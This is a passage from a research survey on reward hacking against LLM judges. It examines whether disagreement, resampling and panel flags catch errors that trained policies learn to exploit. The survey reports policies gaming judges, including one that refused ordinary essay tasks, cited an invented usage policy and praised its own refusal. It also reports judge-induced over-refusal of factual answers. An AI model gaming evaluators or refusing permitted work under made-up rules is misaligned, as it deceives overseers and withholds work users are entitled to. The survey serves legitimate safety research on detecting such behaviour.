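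Five of the seven judges always chose their most probable reply, and at least four of the six takeovers happened against judges of this kind. Their verdicts could hardly vary under resampling, before or after a takeover. The trick did, however, come to work on more problems. The experiment therefore shows that training can move a policy toward errors that a judge makes on more problems, but not whether a policy with a choice would favor errors that the judge repeats under resampling over errors that it makes only sometimes.

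### Errors that survive a new prompt and a new judge

When a judge repeats an error, rewording the prompt or asking another model can still produce a contradictory verdict. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tried both on tasks with no answer to check, such as writing an essay or giving advice. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, in place of a gold label. They trained smaller Qwen judges to imitate its scores, from 0 to 9, and then trained policies against those judges. Only some of the Qwen judges reasoned before giving a score.

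Most policies trained against the judges that scored immediately eventually reached the maximum score of 9, while the gold judge's scores for them rose and then fell. Since the reward was the judge's expected score, a near-maximum reward means that the judge's scores can vary little. A score between 0 and 9 with mean $s$ has a variance of at most $s(9-s)$, so its standard deviation can be as high as 4.5 when the mean is 4.5 but no more than 0.3 when the mean is 8.99. A flag based on the spread of that judge's scores would therefore stop flagging these outputs. A comparison with the gold judge would still reveal these judge-specific errors, because the gold judge gave the same outputs low scores.

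With judges that reasoned before scoring, by contrast, the gold judge's scores for the policies also rose, slowly at first and then quickly after 700 to 1,000 steps. Liu and colleagues read the outputs of an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy and found that it had stopped doing the tasks. When asked for 350 words on habits that make a person successful, it refused, marked the end of its response, and then praised the refusal and quoted an invented usage policy that banned such essays. They found the same kind of behavior in all of the roughly 100 outputs they inspected.

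They then reworded the gold judge's prompt several times, changing its format, content and structure and adding rules aimed at this trick, but the gold judge still failed to detect it. GPT-4.1 was not used in the training, and it compared pairs of answers instead of scoring them singly. It chose the policy's creative writing over Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time. The policy scored only 39% on another set of prompts, so GPT-4.1 was not equally easy to fool on all prompts.

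The reasoning judges had learned from the gold judge's written reasoning and may have picked up its weaknesses, which would partly explain why the policies also fooled the gold judge. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without that material, the resulting policies fooled only the judge they had trained against. This suggests that how closely two judges resemble each other affects whether training finds an error they share. Resemblance doesn't explain why the trick also fooled GPT-4.1.

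The published results are average scores and win rates, which aren't enough to calculate a flag's recall on individual answers. But the trick still worked after rewording, a change of judge, and a change from scoring to comparison, which are most of the variations that inconsistency flags depend on.

### Errors memorized one question at a time

A policy can also find errors that have no pattern, unlike the errors so far, which followed some pattern in how the answer was written. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance used 814 runs to train two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned a reward of 1, a rejected answer earned 0, and "I don't know" earned 0.5.

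One of the graders was deliberately arbitrary. It converted each question-answer pair to a number by a fixed rule and accepted a wrong answer if the number fell within a certain 35% of the possible values. The same wrong answer to the same question always got the same verdict, so repeated grading could not have exposed an error. After training, this grader accepted 83–85% of the policy's wrong answers to the training questions. It accepted only 35–36% on new questions, the rate expected by chance, because the policy had memorized which wrong answers the grader accepted in training.

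This is the clearest case of a policy learning to exploit errors that a resampling flag can't catch. In the experiment by Egashira and colleagues, by contrast, the policies did not exploit the fault that occurred half the time. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but in both the policy exploited errors that repeated reliably.

Real judges showed a milder version of the same effect. On training questions, a judge accepted wrong answers from the policy trained against it 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, compared with 3 points on new questions. Disagreement with another judge could therefore reveal many of these errors on training questions, but a developer who tests a flag only on new questions will see few of them.

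Kenton and colleagues found that skill at convincing a judge carries over to new problems more easily than skill at maths, which seems to suggest the opposite. The difference probably depends on what the policy learns, since a way of writing can be reused on any question, unlike a particular wrong answer. Yue and Vance also found that when a grader rewarded long answers, the policy wrote longer answers to new questions in all 8 runs. Su's headers and the imaginary judges in Kenton and colleagues' experiment are errors that a policy can exploit on any question.

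### When a judge's doubt becomes the policy's refusal

Judges also reject correct answers, and these errors can affect a policy just as strongly. To teach a policy to say "I don't know", Yue and Vance had to make their judges strict. Each judge gave the probability that an answer was correct, and at the strictest setting it accepted only 35% of the untrained model's answers. For one Qwen judge, this meant a threshold of 0.98. That judge rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic because it gave the answer a probability of 0.96.

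The 750 training questions included twelve about capitals of former states that the Llama model answered correctly before training. The judge rejected eleven of those answers. After training, the model refused to name 98% of 187 other former-state capitals, which it had been able to name before and which had not appeared in training. It still named the capitals of present-day countries. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", the model gave the right answer for 94% of the capitals it had refused to name, so training had not erased most of those answers.

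Changing only the twelve verdicts confirmed that they were the cause. With a grader that accepted as many answers as the answer key did, the Llama model refused 5% of the questions about former-state capitals when the grader accepted all twelve training answers and 90% when it rejected them all.

Repeated sampling would have been a poor way to detect this error. A judge that replies Yes with probability 0.96 gives five Yeses in a row 82% of the time. Its replies are consistent, but they contradict the strict threshold's rejection of the answer. If the developer repeats the thresholded verdict instead, the judge rejects the answer every time.

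Using more judges didn't help much, because they rejected many of the same correct answers. When one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of three others also rejected it 76–88% of the time. A majority-vote jury of five judges, set to the same strictness, rejected ten or eleven of the twelve training answers. The policies trained on its verdicts refused 85% and 95% of the questions about former-state capitals.

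An inconsistency flag compares the judge's verdicts on an answer, so it can't catch errors on questions where the trained policy says "I don't know", which earns a fixed reward without any verdict. Suppose the untrained policy gives 100 correct answers about former states, the judge wrongly rejects 60 of them, and the flag catches 24 of those errors. If the trained policy gives only 2 of the 100 answers and says "I don't know" in place of the rest, at most 2 of the 60 errors remain. The judge now appears to make fewer mistakes, although how it judges answers about former states hasn't changed.

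Running the judge on the old answers would reveal its uncertainty but underestimate the damage. Llama models trained with the strict judges refused 62–95% of the questions about capitals of former states where their own judge would have accepted the answer. The overall refusal rate does not reveal the problem, because policies trained by judges withheld 25.5 known answers per 100 new questions, compared with 26.6 for policies whose grader had rejected answers at random. Yue and Vance therefore recommend counting refusals separately for each kind of question, which requires a record of what the policy could answer before training.

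## After training, does disagreement still separate wrong answers from right ones?

In the closest thing to a direct test, disagreement between judges separated wrong answers from right ones poorly before training and slightly worse afterwards. Zhou trained a policy against a judge that had no answer key, then had judges from other model families grade the same answers. Every question had a gold label, so we can calculate how well a disagreement flag would have performed from the published acceptance rates. There appear to be no comparable figures for flags that resample one judge, swap the order of two answers or reword the prompt.

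### Self-play without an answer key

Zhou had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model write four answers to each of 128 questions from GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school maths problems, and then grade its own answers. Zhou paired answers the model accepted with answers it rejected to the same question, and trained on these pairs using direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the accepted answer in each pair more probable relative to the rejected one.

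Zhou deliberately held the policy's accuracy at 21% by making it answer in a fixed format with its reasoning suppressed. A policy that is usually right produces few wrong answers for a lenient judge to accept, so a weak policy shows the problem most clearly.

Averaged over three runs, the judge's acceptance rate on 1,319 test questions rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy went from 21% to 20%. The rise was partly due to changes in the answers, because when Zhou kept the untrained model as the judge, its false acceptance rate on a 128-question subset still rose from 65% to 89%. The wrong answers it accepted were shorter than before and tidily structured but contained arithmetic errors, much like the ones Wang's policies wrote.

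A control run shows that the judge's reward caused the rise. Zhou kept the algorithm and the data but used the answer key to pick the preferred answer in each pair. Accuracy rose by 3 points, and the gap between acceptance and accuracy moved by less than 1 point. Training on the judge's verdicts instead raised acceptance by 14 points and left accuracy flat.

### Five judges grade the same answers

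Zhou next gave the answers from before and after training to four other judges that were not used in the training. The table covers only the run in which the panel's false acceptance rose least. The rates for right answers were calculated by adding the published false acceptance rate to the published difference between the two rates.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, after | Right answers accepted, before | Right answers accepted, after |
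|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (training judge) | 65.1% | 90.6% | 96.4% | 96.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% | 94.5% | 93.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% | 94.6% | 93.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% | 75.0% | 65.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% | 97.1% | 96.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma unanimously | 43.8% | 55.2% | 74.9% | 63.8% |

Every judge accepted more wrong answers after training, including judges from other developers and a Qwen judge more than three times the size of the policy. They also got worse at telling wrong answers from right ones. Llama accepted right answers 27 points more often than wrong ones before training, but only 8 points more often afterward.

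Some errors went from unanimous rejection to unanimous acceptance. Zhou counted 255 answers that all three model families newly accepted after training. Of these, 117 had no accepting votes before training. A unanimous vote has zero entropy, so a flag based on vote entropy would not have marked these 117 answers before or after training.

### The table as a flag

Suppose a developer flags an answer when the training judge accepts it but Llama or Gemma rejects it. The unanimous panel in the last row consists of those three judges. (Zhou reports that three independent judges would have jointly accepted 47% of the wrong answers after training, and 0.906 × 0.568 × 0.918 gives that figure, which confirms that the training judge is a member.) Among wrong answers that the training judge accepts, the share flagged before training is therefore

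$$1 - \frac{0.438}{0.651} = 0.33.$$

The same calculation gives the other entries below. They are calculated from published figures, and Zhou did not test the flag.

| | Accepted wrong answers flagged | Accepted right answers flagged | Ratio | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33% | 22% | 1.5 | 0.55 |
| After training | 39% | 34% | 1.15 | 0.53 |

After training, the flag marks more answers but separates wrong ones from right ones less well. It also helps little if a developer trusts only unflagged answers that the judge accepted. Before training, 72% of the answers the training judge accepted were wrong, and discarding the flagged ones would have lowered that to 69%. After training, discarding them would have lowered it from 79% to 77%.

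The rise from 33% to 39% occurred because the training judge had stopped rejecting wrong answers. The outside judges were also accepting more wrong answers than before, and the share of all wrong answers that at least one of the three judges rejected fell from 56% to 45%.

Across the three runs, the panel accepted an average of 65% of the wrong answers after training. Given the training judge's average acceptance rate, this implies that the flag would have fired on roughly 30% of accepted wrong answers and 25% of accepted right ones. So after training, the flag doesn't reliably fire more often on wrong answers than on right ones, and even if that difference is real, the flag separates the two poorly.

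The size of the decline is uncertain too. In the single run, the training judge accepted only about 260 right answers before training and about as many after it. The gap between the flag's two rates fell from 10 points to 5, a change barely larger than its standard error if the two samples are independent. The evidence that the flag is weak is therefore stronger than the evidence that training weakened it. The gap was already small before training because the training judge often rejected the untrained policy's worst answers, and the flag applies only to answers that judge accepts.

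After training, Llama accounted for nearly all the errors flagged, and the three-family panel worked in practice like a single second judge. Llama accepted 56.8% of wrong answers and the whole panel accepted 55.2%, so Gemma can have added at most 2 points to the share of accepted errors flagged.

Qwen3-14B, a larger judge from the training judge's own family, might have been a better choice. Zhou doesn't report how often the two judges accepted the same answer, but their separate acceptance rates limit how much they could have overlapped. After training, Qwen3-14B must have rejected between 15% and 26% of the wrong answers that the training judge accepted, and between 4% and 7% of the right ones. This puts the AUROC between 0.54 and 0.61, which is still weak but at least as good as for the two judges from other families. Being different from the training judge may therefore matter less than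 being able to do the arithmetic.

### Why a vote can't remove a shared error

Zhou explains the panel's failure with a model. Each wrong answer has a plausibility $s$, which all the judges respond to. Judge $i$ accepts the answer with probability $q_i(s)$, which never falls as $s$ rises, and given $s$ the judges decide independently. A voting rule is monotone if changing one judge's vote from reject to accept never changes the overall verdict from accept to reject. Majority and unanimity rules are monotone.

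For any monotone rule that accepts when every judge does, let $h(s)$ be the probability that the rule accepts a wrong answer of plausibility $s$. Zhou proves that $h$ never falls as $s$ rises, and that

$$h(s) \ge \prod_i q_i(s).$$

To see why, suppose each judge draws a random number between 0 and 1 and accepts if it is at most $q_i(s)$. If $s$ rises while the numbers stay fixed, rejections can turn into acceptances but not the reverse, so a monotone rule can't switch from accepting to rejecting. The inequality holds because the rule always accepts when all the judges accept. If three judges each accept a very plausible wrong answer with probability 0.99, any such rule accepts it at least 97% of the time.

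Accepting only unflagged answers is a unanimity rule, so the theorem covers it. A rule outside the theorem would have to treat an extra acceptance as a reason to doubt an answer, and would tend to reject good answers too.

The theorem assumes that every judge responds to the same plausibility. A judge that worked out the sum and ignored how the solution read would not fit the model. The data support the assumption only in part. Zhou's three judges did tend to err together. After training, they unanimously accepted 581 wrong answers, compared with about 497 expected if their errors were independent. But Llama still rejected 43% of wrong answers, so the policy had not reached a region where every judge accepts everything. The flag did badly mainly because Llama also rejected 35% of right answers, which the theorem does not cover.

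### Other policies, other tasks

Zhou repeated the self-play five times with different random seeds, using a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model in both roles. The judge's false acceptance rate rose from 54% to between 75% and 82% in three runs but did not rise in the other two, which serve as controls.

A Qwen judge that wasn't used in training graded the answers from three of these runs. Before training, it accepted 35% of the wrong answers. After training, it accepted 62% and 64% in the two runs where the policy had learned to fool Gemma, the training judge, and 31% in the run where it hadn't.

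Before training, Gemma accepted 54% of wrong answers and both judges accepted 32%, so Qwen would have flagged about 41% of Gemma's false acceptances. After training, it would have flagged 26% to 28% in the two affected runs. The flag therefore caught a smaller share of accepted errors after training, whereas the share rose in the Qwen run in the table. Whether it rises or falls depends on how much of the training judge's new leniency the outside judge shares. False alarms can't be calculated for this pair, so it isn't known whether the flag's AUROC fell.

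How much harm a weak flag does depends on how often the policy is wrong. If $a$ is accuracy, the judge's acceptance rate exceeds accuracy by

$$(1-a)\times\text{(false acceptance rate)} - a\times\text{(false rejection rate)},$$

which can't be more than $1-a$. With reasoning switched on, the Qwen policy got 84% of a related set of questions right. After self-play the judge still accepted 54% of its wrong answers, but only about 10% of all the accepted answers were wrong, compared with 79% under the restricted format. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions where the policy started at 89%, Zhou found no inflation at all.

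Best-of-n selection produces the same pattern. Zhou had a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and used hidden unit tests as the gold label. When the same model picked the program it rated highest, its acceptance rate exceeded the true pass rate by 20 points with one candidate and 59 points with sixteen. The true pass rate rose only from 27% to 29%. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen judge choosing from the same programs had a gap of 38 points with sixteen candidates.

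### A judge that commits to an answer first

Disagreement did work well in one form, when Zhou compared the policy's answer with one the judge had worked out itself. Prompting the judge to solve the problem independently and reject when uncertain still left a false acceptance rate of 71.9% on the trained policy's answers. Zhou then required the judge to write "My answer:" and a result before comparing, and counted an answer as accepted only if the two results matched. The false acceptance rate fell to 1.2%. The judge could see the policy's answer in both cases.

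The 1.2% comes from a 128-question sample and amounts to about one accepted wrong answer. It is supported by a stricter version on the full test set, in which Zhou hid the policy's answer altogether and had the judge solve each problem itself. The false acceptance rate was 1.2% before training and 1.0% after, and the judge accepted 97% of right answers. Committing first also worked for Llama, with a false acceptance rate of 3.5%.

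There is a simple reason why the rate stays low. If the judge reaches its own answer independently, it accepts a wrong answer only by arriving at the same wrong answer, and it must have got the problem wrong to do that. So

$$\text{false acceptance rate} \le 1 - \text{solving accuracy},$$

where the accuracy is the judge's own on the problems that the policy got wrong. The Qwen judge solved 93% of the problems, which puts the ceiling at 7%. The actual rate is lower because even when the judge errs, it rarely makes the policy's particular error. Zhou also uses the bound as a test of independence. A judge that accepts 71.9% of wrong answers when its ceiling is 7% can't have been answering independently, whatever its instructions were.

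This check can flag answers that the ordinary judge accepts but that differ from the judge's own blind solution. By calculation from the published rates, it would flag about 99% of the wrong answers accepted after training and at most about 3% of the right ones, for an AUROC of about 0.98. The panel's flag had an AUROC of 0.53 on answers from the same policy.

The check also kept working when Zhou trained against it. With blind solving as the reward, the judge accepted none of roughly 380 wrong answers across three runs. Accuracy stayed about the same, so the better reward prevented the inflation but did not improve the policy's maths.

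The conditions were favourable, though, because the judge solved 93% of the problems while the policy, the same model with its reasoning suppressed, solved 21%. A developer training a policy at the edge of what any model can do has no judge that far ahead of it. If the judge and the policy tend to make the same mistakes, the judge will also be least accurate on the problems where the check matters most, which raises the ceiling.

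On the coding problems, making the weaker 1.7-billion-parameter judge commit to its own solution before choosing among sixteen programs widened the gap between its acceptance rate and the true pass rate from 59 points to 64. Zhou attributes this to the judge's own solutions, which were mostly wrong. The 8-billion-parameter judge's gap narrowed from 38 points to 23, and a 14-billion-parameter judge did no better than that.

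Even the capable judges kept a sizeable gap on code, probably because two correct programs rarely match word for word. The judge still has to decide whether the policy's program does the same thing as its own, so it can again be persuaded that a wrong program is right. The bound requires a final answer that can be checked by exact match, which excludes essays, advice and most other open-ended work.

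### When stronger judges do object

Developers often score open-ended responses with a rubric, a list of criteria written for each prompt. The judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy this way on medical and science questions. They used either a weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, gpt-oss-120b. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 applied the same rubrics to the same responses but did not affect the reward.

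Their measure looks only at what the policy has just learned. Every 25 training steps, they found the criteria that the training judge now credited but had not credited at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of those criteria that all three panel members reject:

$$\frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}.$$

Here $w$ is a criterion's weight, $N$ is 1 if the training judge has newly credited it and 0 otherwise, and $J$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects it and 0 otherwise. If the newly credited criteria have a total weight of 10 and the panel unanimously rejects criteria that account for 4 of that 10, the rate is 40%.

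With the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar rise of about 25 points when they trained policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters against the weak medical judge.

This is the rise in disagreement that theory predicts when a policy trains against one judge and the other judges aren't used in training. It is also much clearer than anything in Zhou's data. The main difference may be that the outside judges here were far more capable than GPT-4o-mini, while Zhou's were small models that had difficulty checking the same sums.

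Results on HealthBench, an outside benchmark of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, suggest that the panel's objections were valid. The policy trained against the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained against the strong judge was still improving at the end of training.

These results don't measure the recall of a disagreement flag (the share of errors it catches), because errors are themselves defined as answers the panel rejects. Mahmoud and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds on the share of incorrect credits, since they count only unanimous rejections. That holds if the panel is right whenever it unanimously rejects. The panel members scored 79% to 81% on a measure of agreement with human graders (macro-F1), about as well as human graders agree with one another, so they are good judges but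 can still be wrong.

The errors the panel exposed were ordinary. GPT-5.4 described the reason for each of 53,447 incorrect credits, and Mahmoud and colleagues grouped the descriptions. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the response met only some of them. In 35%, the judge credited something the response only implied or left out. In 29%, the judge accepted a related idea, or just the right topic, in place of the specific claim.

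These proportions hardly changed during training and were nearly the same for both training judges, although the weak one produced about seven times as many errors. The policy seems to have made the judge's existing kinds of mistakes more common instead of finding a new kind. But all these cases come from disagreements, so the list omits any error that the panel shared with the training judge.

### When strong judges agree on the wrong thing

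Mahmoud and colleagues found evidence of such a shared failure by removing the rubric. They had the panel's three models compare responses from the policy trained against the strong medical judge with responses from the untrained model. The panel preferred the trained policy's response on 85.8% of prompts when it saw the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's response on 78.4% when it didn't.

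Both figures can hold only if the panel's preference reversed on at least 64% of prompts. Without the rubric, the panel rated the trained policy's responses as more complete (by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale) but less accurate (by 0.85), less relevant (by 1.10) and much less concise (by 2.91). The three judges agreed on the direction of these changes, so comparing the judges with each other would have revealed little.

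In one sense the judges were right, because the responses did meet more of the criteria. The fault lay largely in the rubrics, which gave about 90% of their weight to including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% to penalizing errors or unwanted material. Mahmoud and colleagues show that the gains came with longer responses and more incorrect claims, but they did not change the rubrics to test whether the imbalance was the cause.

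Showing and then withholding the rubric is a large change to the grading instructions, so a reversal in the judge's preference is a kind of inconsistency flag. It would work well as a warning about a whole training run. It is much less useful for individual responses, because it flags at least 64% of prompts, and people would still have to decide which of the two preferences was right in each case.

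Mahmoud and colleagues also report another run-level warning sign that needs no second judge. They put the rubric into the policy's prompt, sampled ten responses, and measured how much less probable those responses were without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to do what the rubric asks without being prompted. Within each run, this measure correlated with the panel's reward at 0.91 to 0.97. It reached its best value within 100 steps of the panel's peak, while the weak judge's reward kept rising until the end of training or close to it. Like Zhang, Ton and colleagues' uncertainty curves, it only helps decide when to stop training.

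### Flags that vary one judge

No published study tests resampling, order-swapping or rewording a single judge on a policy both before and after training against that judge. Su's five repeated gradings come closest, but they cover only the trained policy. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reports that 21.2% of an LLM judge's outcomes on individual prompts changed on an identical rerun, for two models chosen because they were almost evenly matched. Its appendix lists preference data for reinforcement learning among the uses that such instability might disrupt, but the paper did not test any of these effects.

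In Zhou's figures for the 128-question subset, the judge accepted 89% of the trained policy's wrong answers under the usual prompt and 71.9% under a reworded prompt that told it to solve the problem itself. Flagging answers accepted under the usual prompt but rejected under the reworded one would therefore have caught between 19% and 32% of the wrong answers accepted under the usual prompt. Without the matching rates for right answers and for the untrained policy, it isn't possible to tell whether training helped or hurt this flag.

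Another of Zhou's comparisons shows that verdicts can be very sensitive to a prompt's wording even when a change in verdict carries almost no information about error. Llama judged programs from an untrained policy under a strict prompt and a more balanced one. It accepted 92% of wrong programs and 97% of right ones under the balanced prompt, but 0% and 10% under the strict prompt. Of the programs accepted under the balanced prompt, a flag for changed verdicts would have marked every wrong one and at least 90% of the right ones. The flag would have perfect recall on these programs but an AUROC of at most 0.55.

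Stress tests vary the answer instead of the judge, for instance with surface changes like the headers in Su's test. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared surface changes with changes to the quality the judge was supposed to assess, using seven judges on ordinary responses. Where the judges were steadiest under surface changes, they scored 0.945 for steadiness but only 0.319 for sensitivity to changes in that quality. Chen and colleagues also prove that neither score determines the other.

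Researchers can also plant a known weakness in the judge and check whether a policy learns to exploit it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a testbed for this and describes the detection of semantic hacking in rubric-based training as largely unexplored. Gupta and Joshi review an experiment with eight planted biases, in which policies exploited six after 68 to 478 training steps. Policies took longer to exploit biases that were less closely related to the task. An auditing agent with no access to the judge identified all six affected runs, so developers can detect at least some exploitation without querying the judge again.

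## What happens when disagreement is made part of the reward?

A flag used only to monitor training doesn't affect what the policy learns. If the developer subtracts disagreement from the reward, the policy can raise its reward by causing less disagreement, either by avoiding answers that fool only some of the judges or by writing answers that fool all of them. In most experiments with reward models, penalizing disagreement reduces overoptimization, but the errors that remain tend to be ones that disagreement can't reveal.

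### Penalties and worst-case scores

Suppose $J$ judges score a response, and their scores $r_j$ have mean $\bar r$ and standard deviation $s$. The two usual ways to charge for disagreement are

$$R_{\mathrm{penalty}} = \bar r - \lambda s, \qquad R_{\mathrm{worst}} = \min_j r_j,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the price of disagreement. Some researchers subtract the variance $s^2$ instead of $s$. Under the worst-case rule, a response scores only as high as its harshest judge allows.

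With three judges that answer 1 or 0, and $\lambda = 1$, the rewards are:

| Judges that accept | Mean | Mean minus standard deviation | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.33 | −0.14 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the last dissenting judge also approves an answer, the mean rises by 0.33, the penalized reward by 0.80 and the worst-case reward by 1. These increases are the same whether the answer is right or wrong, so the penalized and worst-case rewards give the policy a stronger incentive than the mean does to find wrong answers that every judge approves.

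Whether penalizing disagreement helps depends on how the judges' errors vary. In the Gaussian model of a panel, disagreement is independent of both the response's quality and the panel's average error, so subtracting it from the reward only adds noise to the selection.

A penalty for disagreement becomes useful when some responses are harder to score than others. In the earlier example, four judges make errors that are twice as large on unfamiliar responses. If true quality has a mean of zero and a variance of 1, a response with an average panel score of 2 has an expected quality of 1.15 if it is familiar and 0.51 if it is unfamiliar. Marking down responses with a large spread in scores is sensible because most of them are unfamiliar. But about one unfamiliar response in seven has a score variance below the average for familiar ones, and a policy trained on the penalized reward has an incentive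 to find those responses.

### Gains with small reward models

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested these rules using Gao and colleagues' design. The gold reward model had 7 billion parameters, and the five proxies had 44 million each. The proxies shared a pretrained model and differed only in their random seeds. In one version, the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels because human annotators disagree roughly that often.

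The best-of-n experiments used up to 12,500 candidates. Ensembles raised the final gold score over the average single proxy by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, optimizing the ensemble's plain mean still led to overoptimization, but using the worst-case rule or a variance penalty did not.

Overoptimization was harder to control in reinforcement learning. Both rules reduced it, but stopping it altogether also required a KL penalty. A weight of 0.01 was enough and did not notably hurt performance. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be twenty times as strong, and the policy improved much less.

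Coste and colleagues also tracked the variance of the five models' scores. With noisy labels, it grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean, but only about 20% when it trained on the penalized reward. They think this shows that the penalty stops the policy from exploiting any one faulty model, and the better gold scores support that interpretation.

The same result is less encouraging for using disagreement to flag errors. The 20% figure appears to come from training without a KL penalty, where some overoptimization remained. If so, the remaining errors were barely visible in the variance, and a threshold set on ordinary responses would have missed most of them.

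The experiment also favoured ensembles, because random label flips contain no systematic bias for all five models to learn. Human preferences may contain such a bias.

### Diversity helps more than the penalty

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences and reached a less hopeful conclusion. They built ensembles of five reward models whose members either shared a pretraining seed and differed only in fine-tuning, or each had their own pretraining seed. The table shows the average score the larger T5 model gave to policies trained against the smallest reward models, which have 220 million parameters.

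| Reward | Summaries, KL weight 0.1 | Summaries, KL weight 0.01 | Conversation, KL weight 0.1 | Conversation, KL weight 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | −0.40 | −1.78 | 1.43 | −0.35 |
| Shared pretraining seed, mean | −0.39 | −1.31 | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Shared pretraining seed, mean minus standard deviation | −0.36 | −1.19 | 1.43 | 0.24 |
| Different pretraining seeds, mean | −0.37 | −0.82 | 1.51 | 1.22 |
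| Different pretraining seeds, mean minus standard deviation | −0.33 | −0.96 | 1.34 | 0.64 |

Every policy scored worse when the researchers loosened the KL penalty, so none of the ensembles eliminated overoptimization at this size. All of them beat the single model under the weak KL penalty. Using different pretraining seeds helped more than charging for disagreement. The charge helped slightly when the models shared a pretraining seed and hurt when they didn't. (Small differences in the table may be chance.)

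The largest reward models, with 3 billion parameters, showed the same ordering in best-of-64. The larger T5 model rated the summary chosen by a single reward model above one from the starting policy 85.3% of the time. The figure was 87.3% for the mean of models with a shared pretraining seed and 90.0% for the mean of models with different seeds. With different seeds, subtracting the standard deviation gave 89.5% and the worst-case rule 88.3%, so neither improved on the mean.

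### Exploits that every reward model liked

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for ways the trained policies' outputs differed sharply from both the starting policy's outputs and the preference data. They found five such differences that ensembles with different pretraining seeds did not prevent.

In the conversation task, the policy learned to answer with lists. About 8% of responses in the preference data were lists, and they were equally common among preferred and rejected responses. After training against the ensemble, about 50% of outputs were lists. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, as did the longest passage copied from the post. Annotators had slightly preferred longer summaries, and training greatly exaggerated that preference. When the reward was factual consistency, the policy instead wrote shorter news summaries with fewer numbers, which left fewer claims that could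 be wrong.

These results are for the ensemble's mean, so they don't directly show that the exploits survive a penalty. But a penalty acts only on differences between the models' scores, so it would do little to discourage a feature that all five reward. It was most likely to work against the lists, since only three of the five models led their own policies to use lists about half the time.

Researchers are still developing penalties for disagreement. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reduces the reward according to ensemble disagreement and simulated variation in human feedback. GRPO standardizes the scores in a group as if all were equally reliable. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* addresses this weakness and reports less reward hacking on three preference datasets. Better uncertainty estimates may catch errors that the simple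 spread of scores misses, but estimates that depend only on disagreement won't catch errors the judges share.

### A unanimous panel as the reward

When judges either accept or reject an output, the worst-case rule rewards it only if every judge accepts. Zhou trained a policy on this reward, using the panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges. Over three runs, the panel's false acceptance rate rose from 41% to 73%, while accuracy did not change.

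By the published figures, the panel was worse at detecting errors after training. Before training, flagging every answer that the panel didn't accept unanimously would flag 59% of wrong answers and 23% of right ones, for an AUROC of 0.68. After training, it would flag 27% of wrong answers and 21% of right ones, for an AUROC of 0.53.

Most of that loss also occurred when the panel only watched. In the runs where the policy trained on its own verdicts, the panel's AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.54. The difference is in how many wrong answers passed. The panel ended up accepting 65% of wrong answers when it watched and 73% when it supplied the reward. (The first figure comes from the full test set and the second from a 128-question subset, so the comparison is rough.)

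Training on the panel also led a judge outside it to accept more wrong answers than training on the policy's own verdicts did. The share of wrong answers that Qwen3-14B accepted rose from 56% to 85% with the panel, and ended at 77% when the policy trained on its own verdicts. An answer that judges from three model families will accept apparently needs a kind of plausibility that also works on a fourth judge.

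Zhou's theorem about votes covers this reward but not every reward that penalizes disagreement. In the table for three judges, an output that one judge accepts earns less than an output that none accept, which breaks monotonicity. This does not protect against an error that all the judges share, because unanimous acceptance still earns the maximum. A jury can also preserve a false rejection that its members share, as the five-judge jury in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* preserved its members' doubts about former capitals.

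Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, used a softer rule. Four models each gave the probability that a maths solution was correct, and the reward was the average of the logarithms of those probabilities. Under this rule, one low probability reduces the reward sharply, even when the other judges approve. If three judges give 0.9 and one gives 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.68, but averaging the logarithms gives the equivalent of 0.29.

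The policy's accuracy improved at first. With longer training, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising, as had happened when the policy was its only judge. The policy had found reasoning templates that most of the four judges endorsed even when the solution was wrong. Adding judges made the reward smoother but didn't prevent the collapse in accuracy. In a run where the policy judged itself, showing the judge the true answer on just 1% of training questions largely prevented the collapse.

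### Comparing the rules on the same answers

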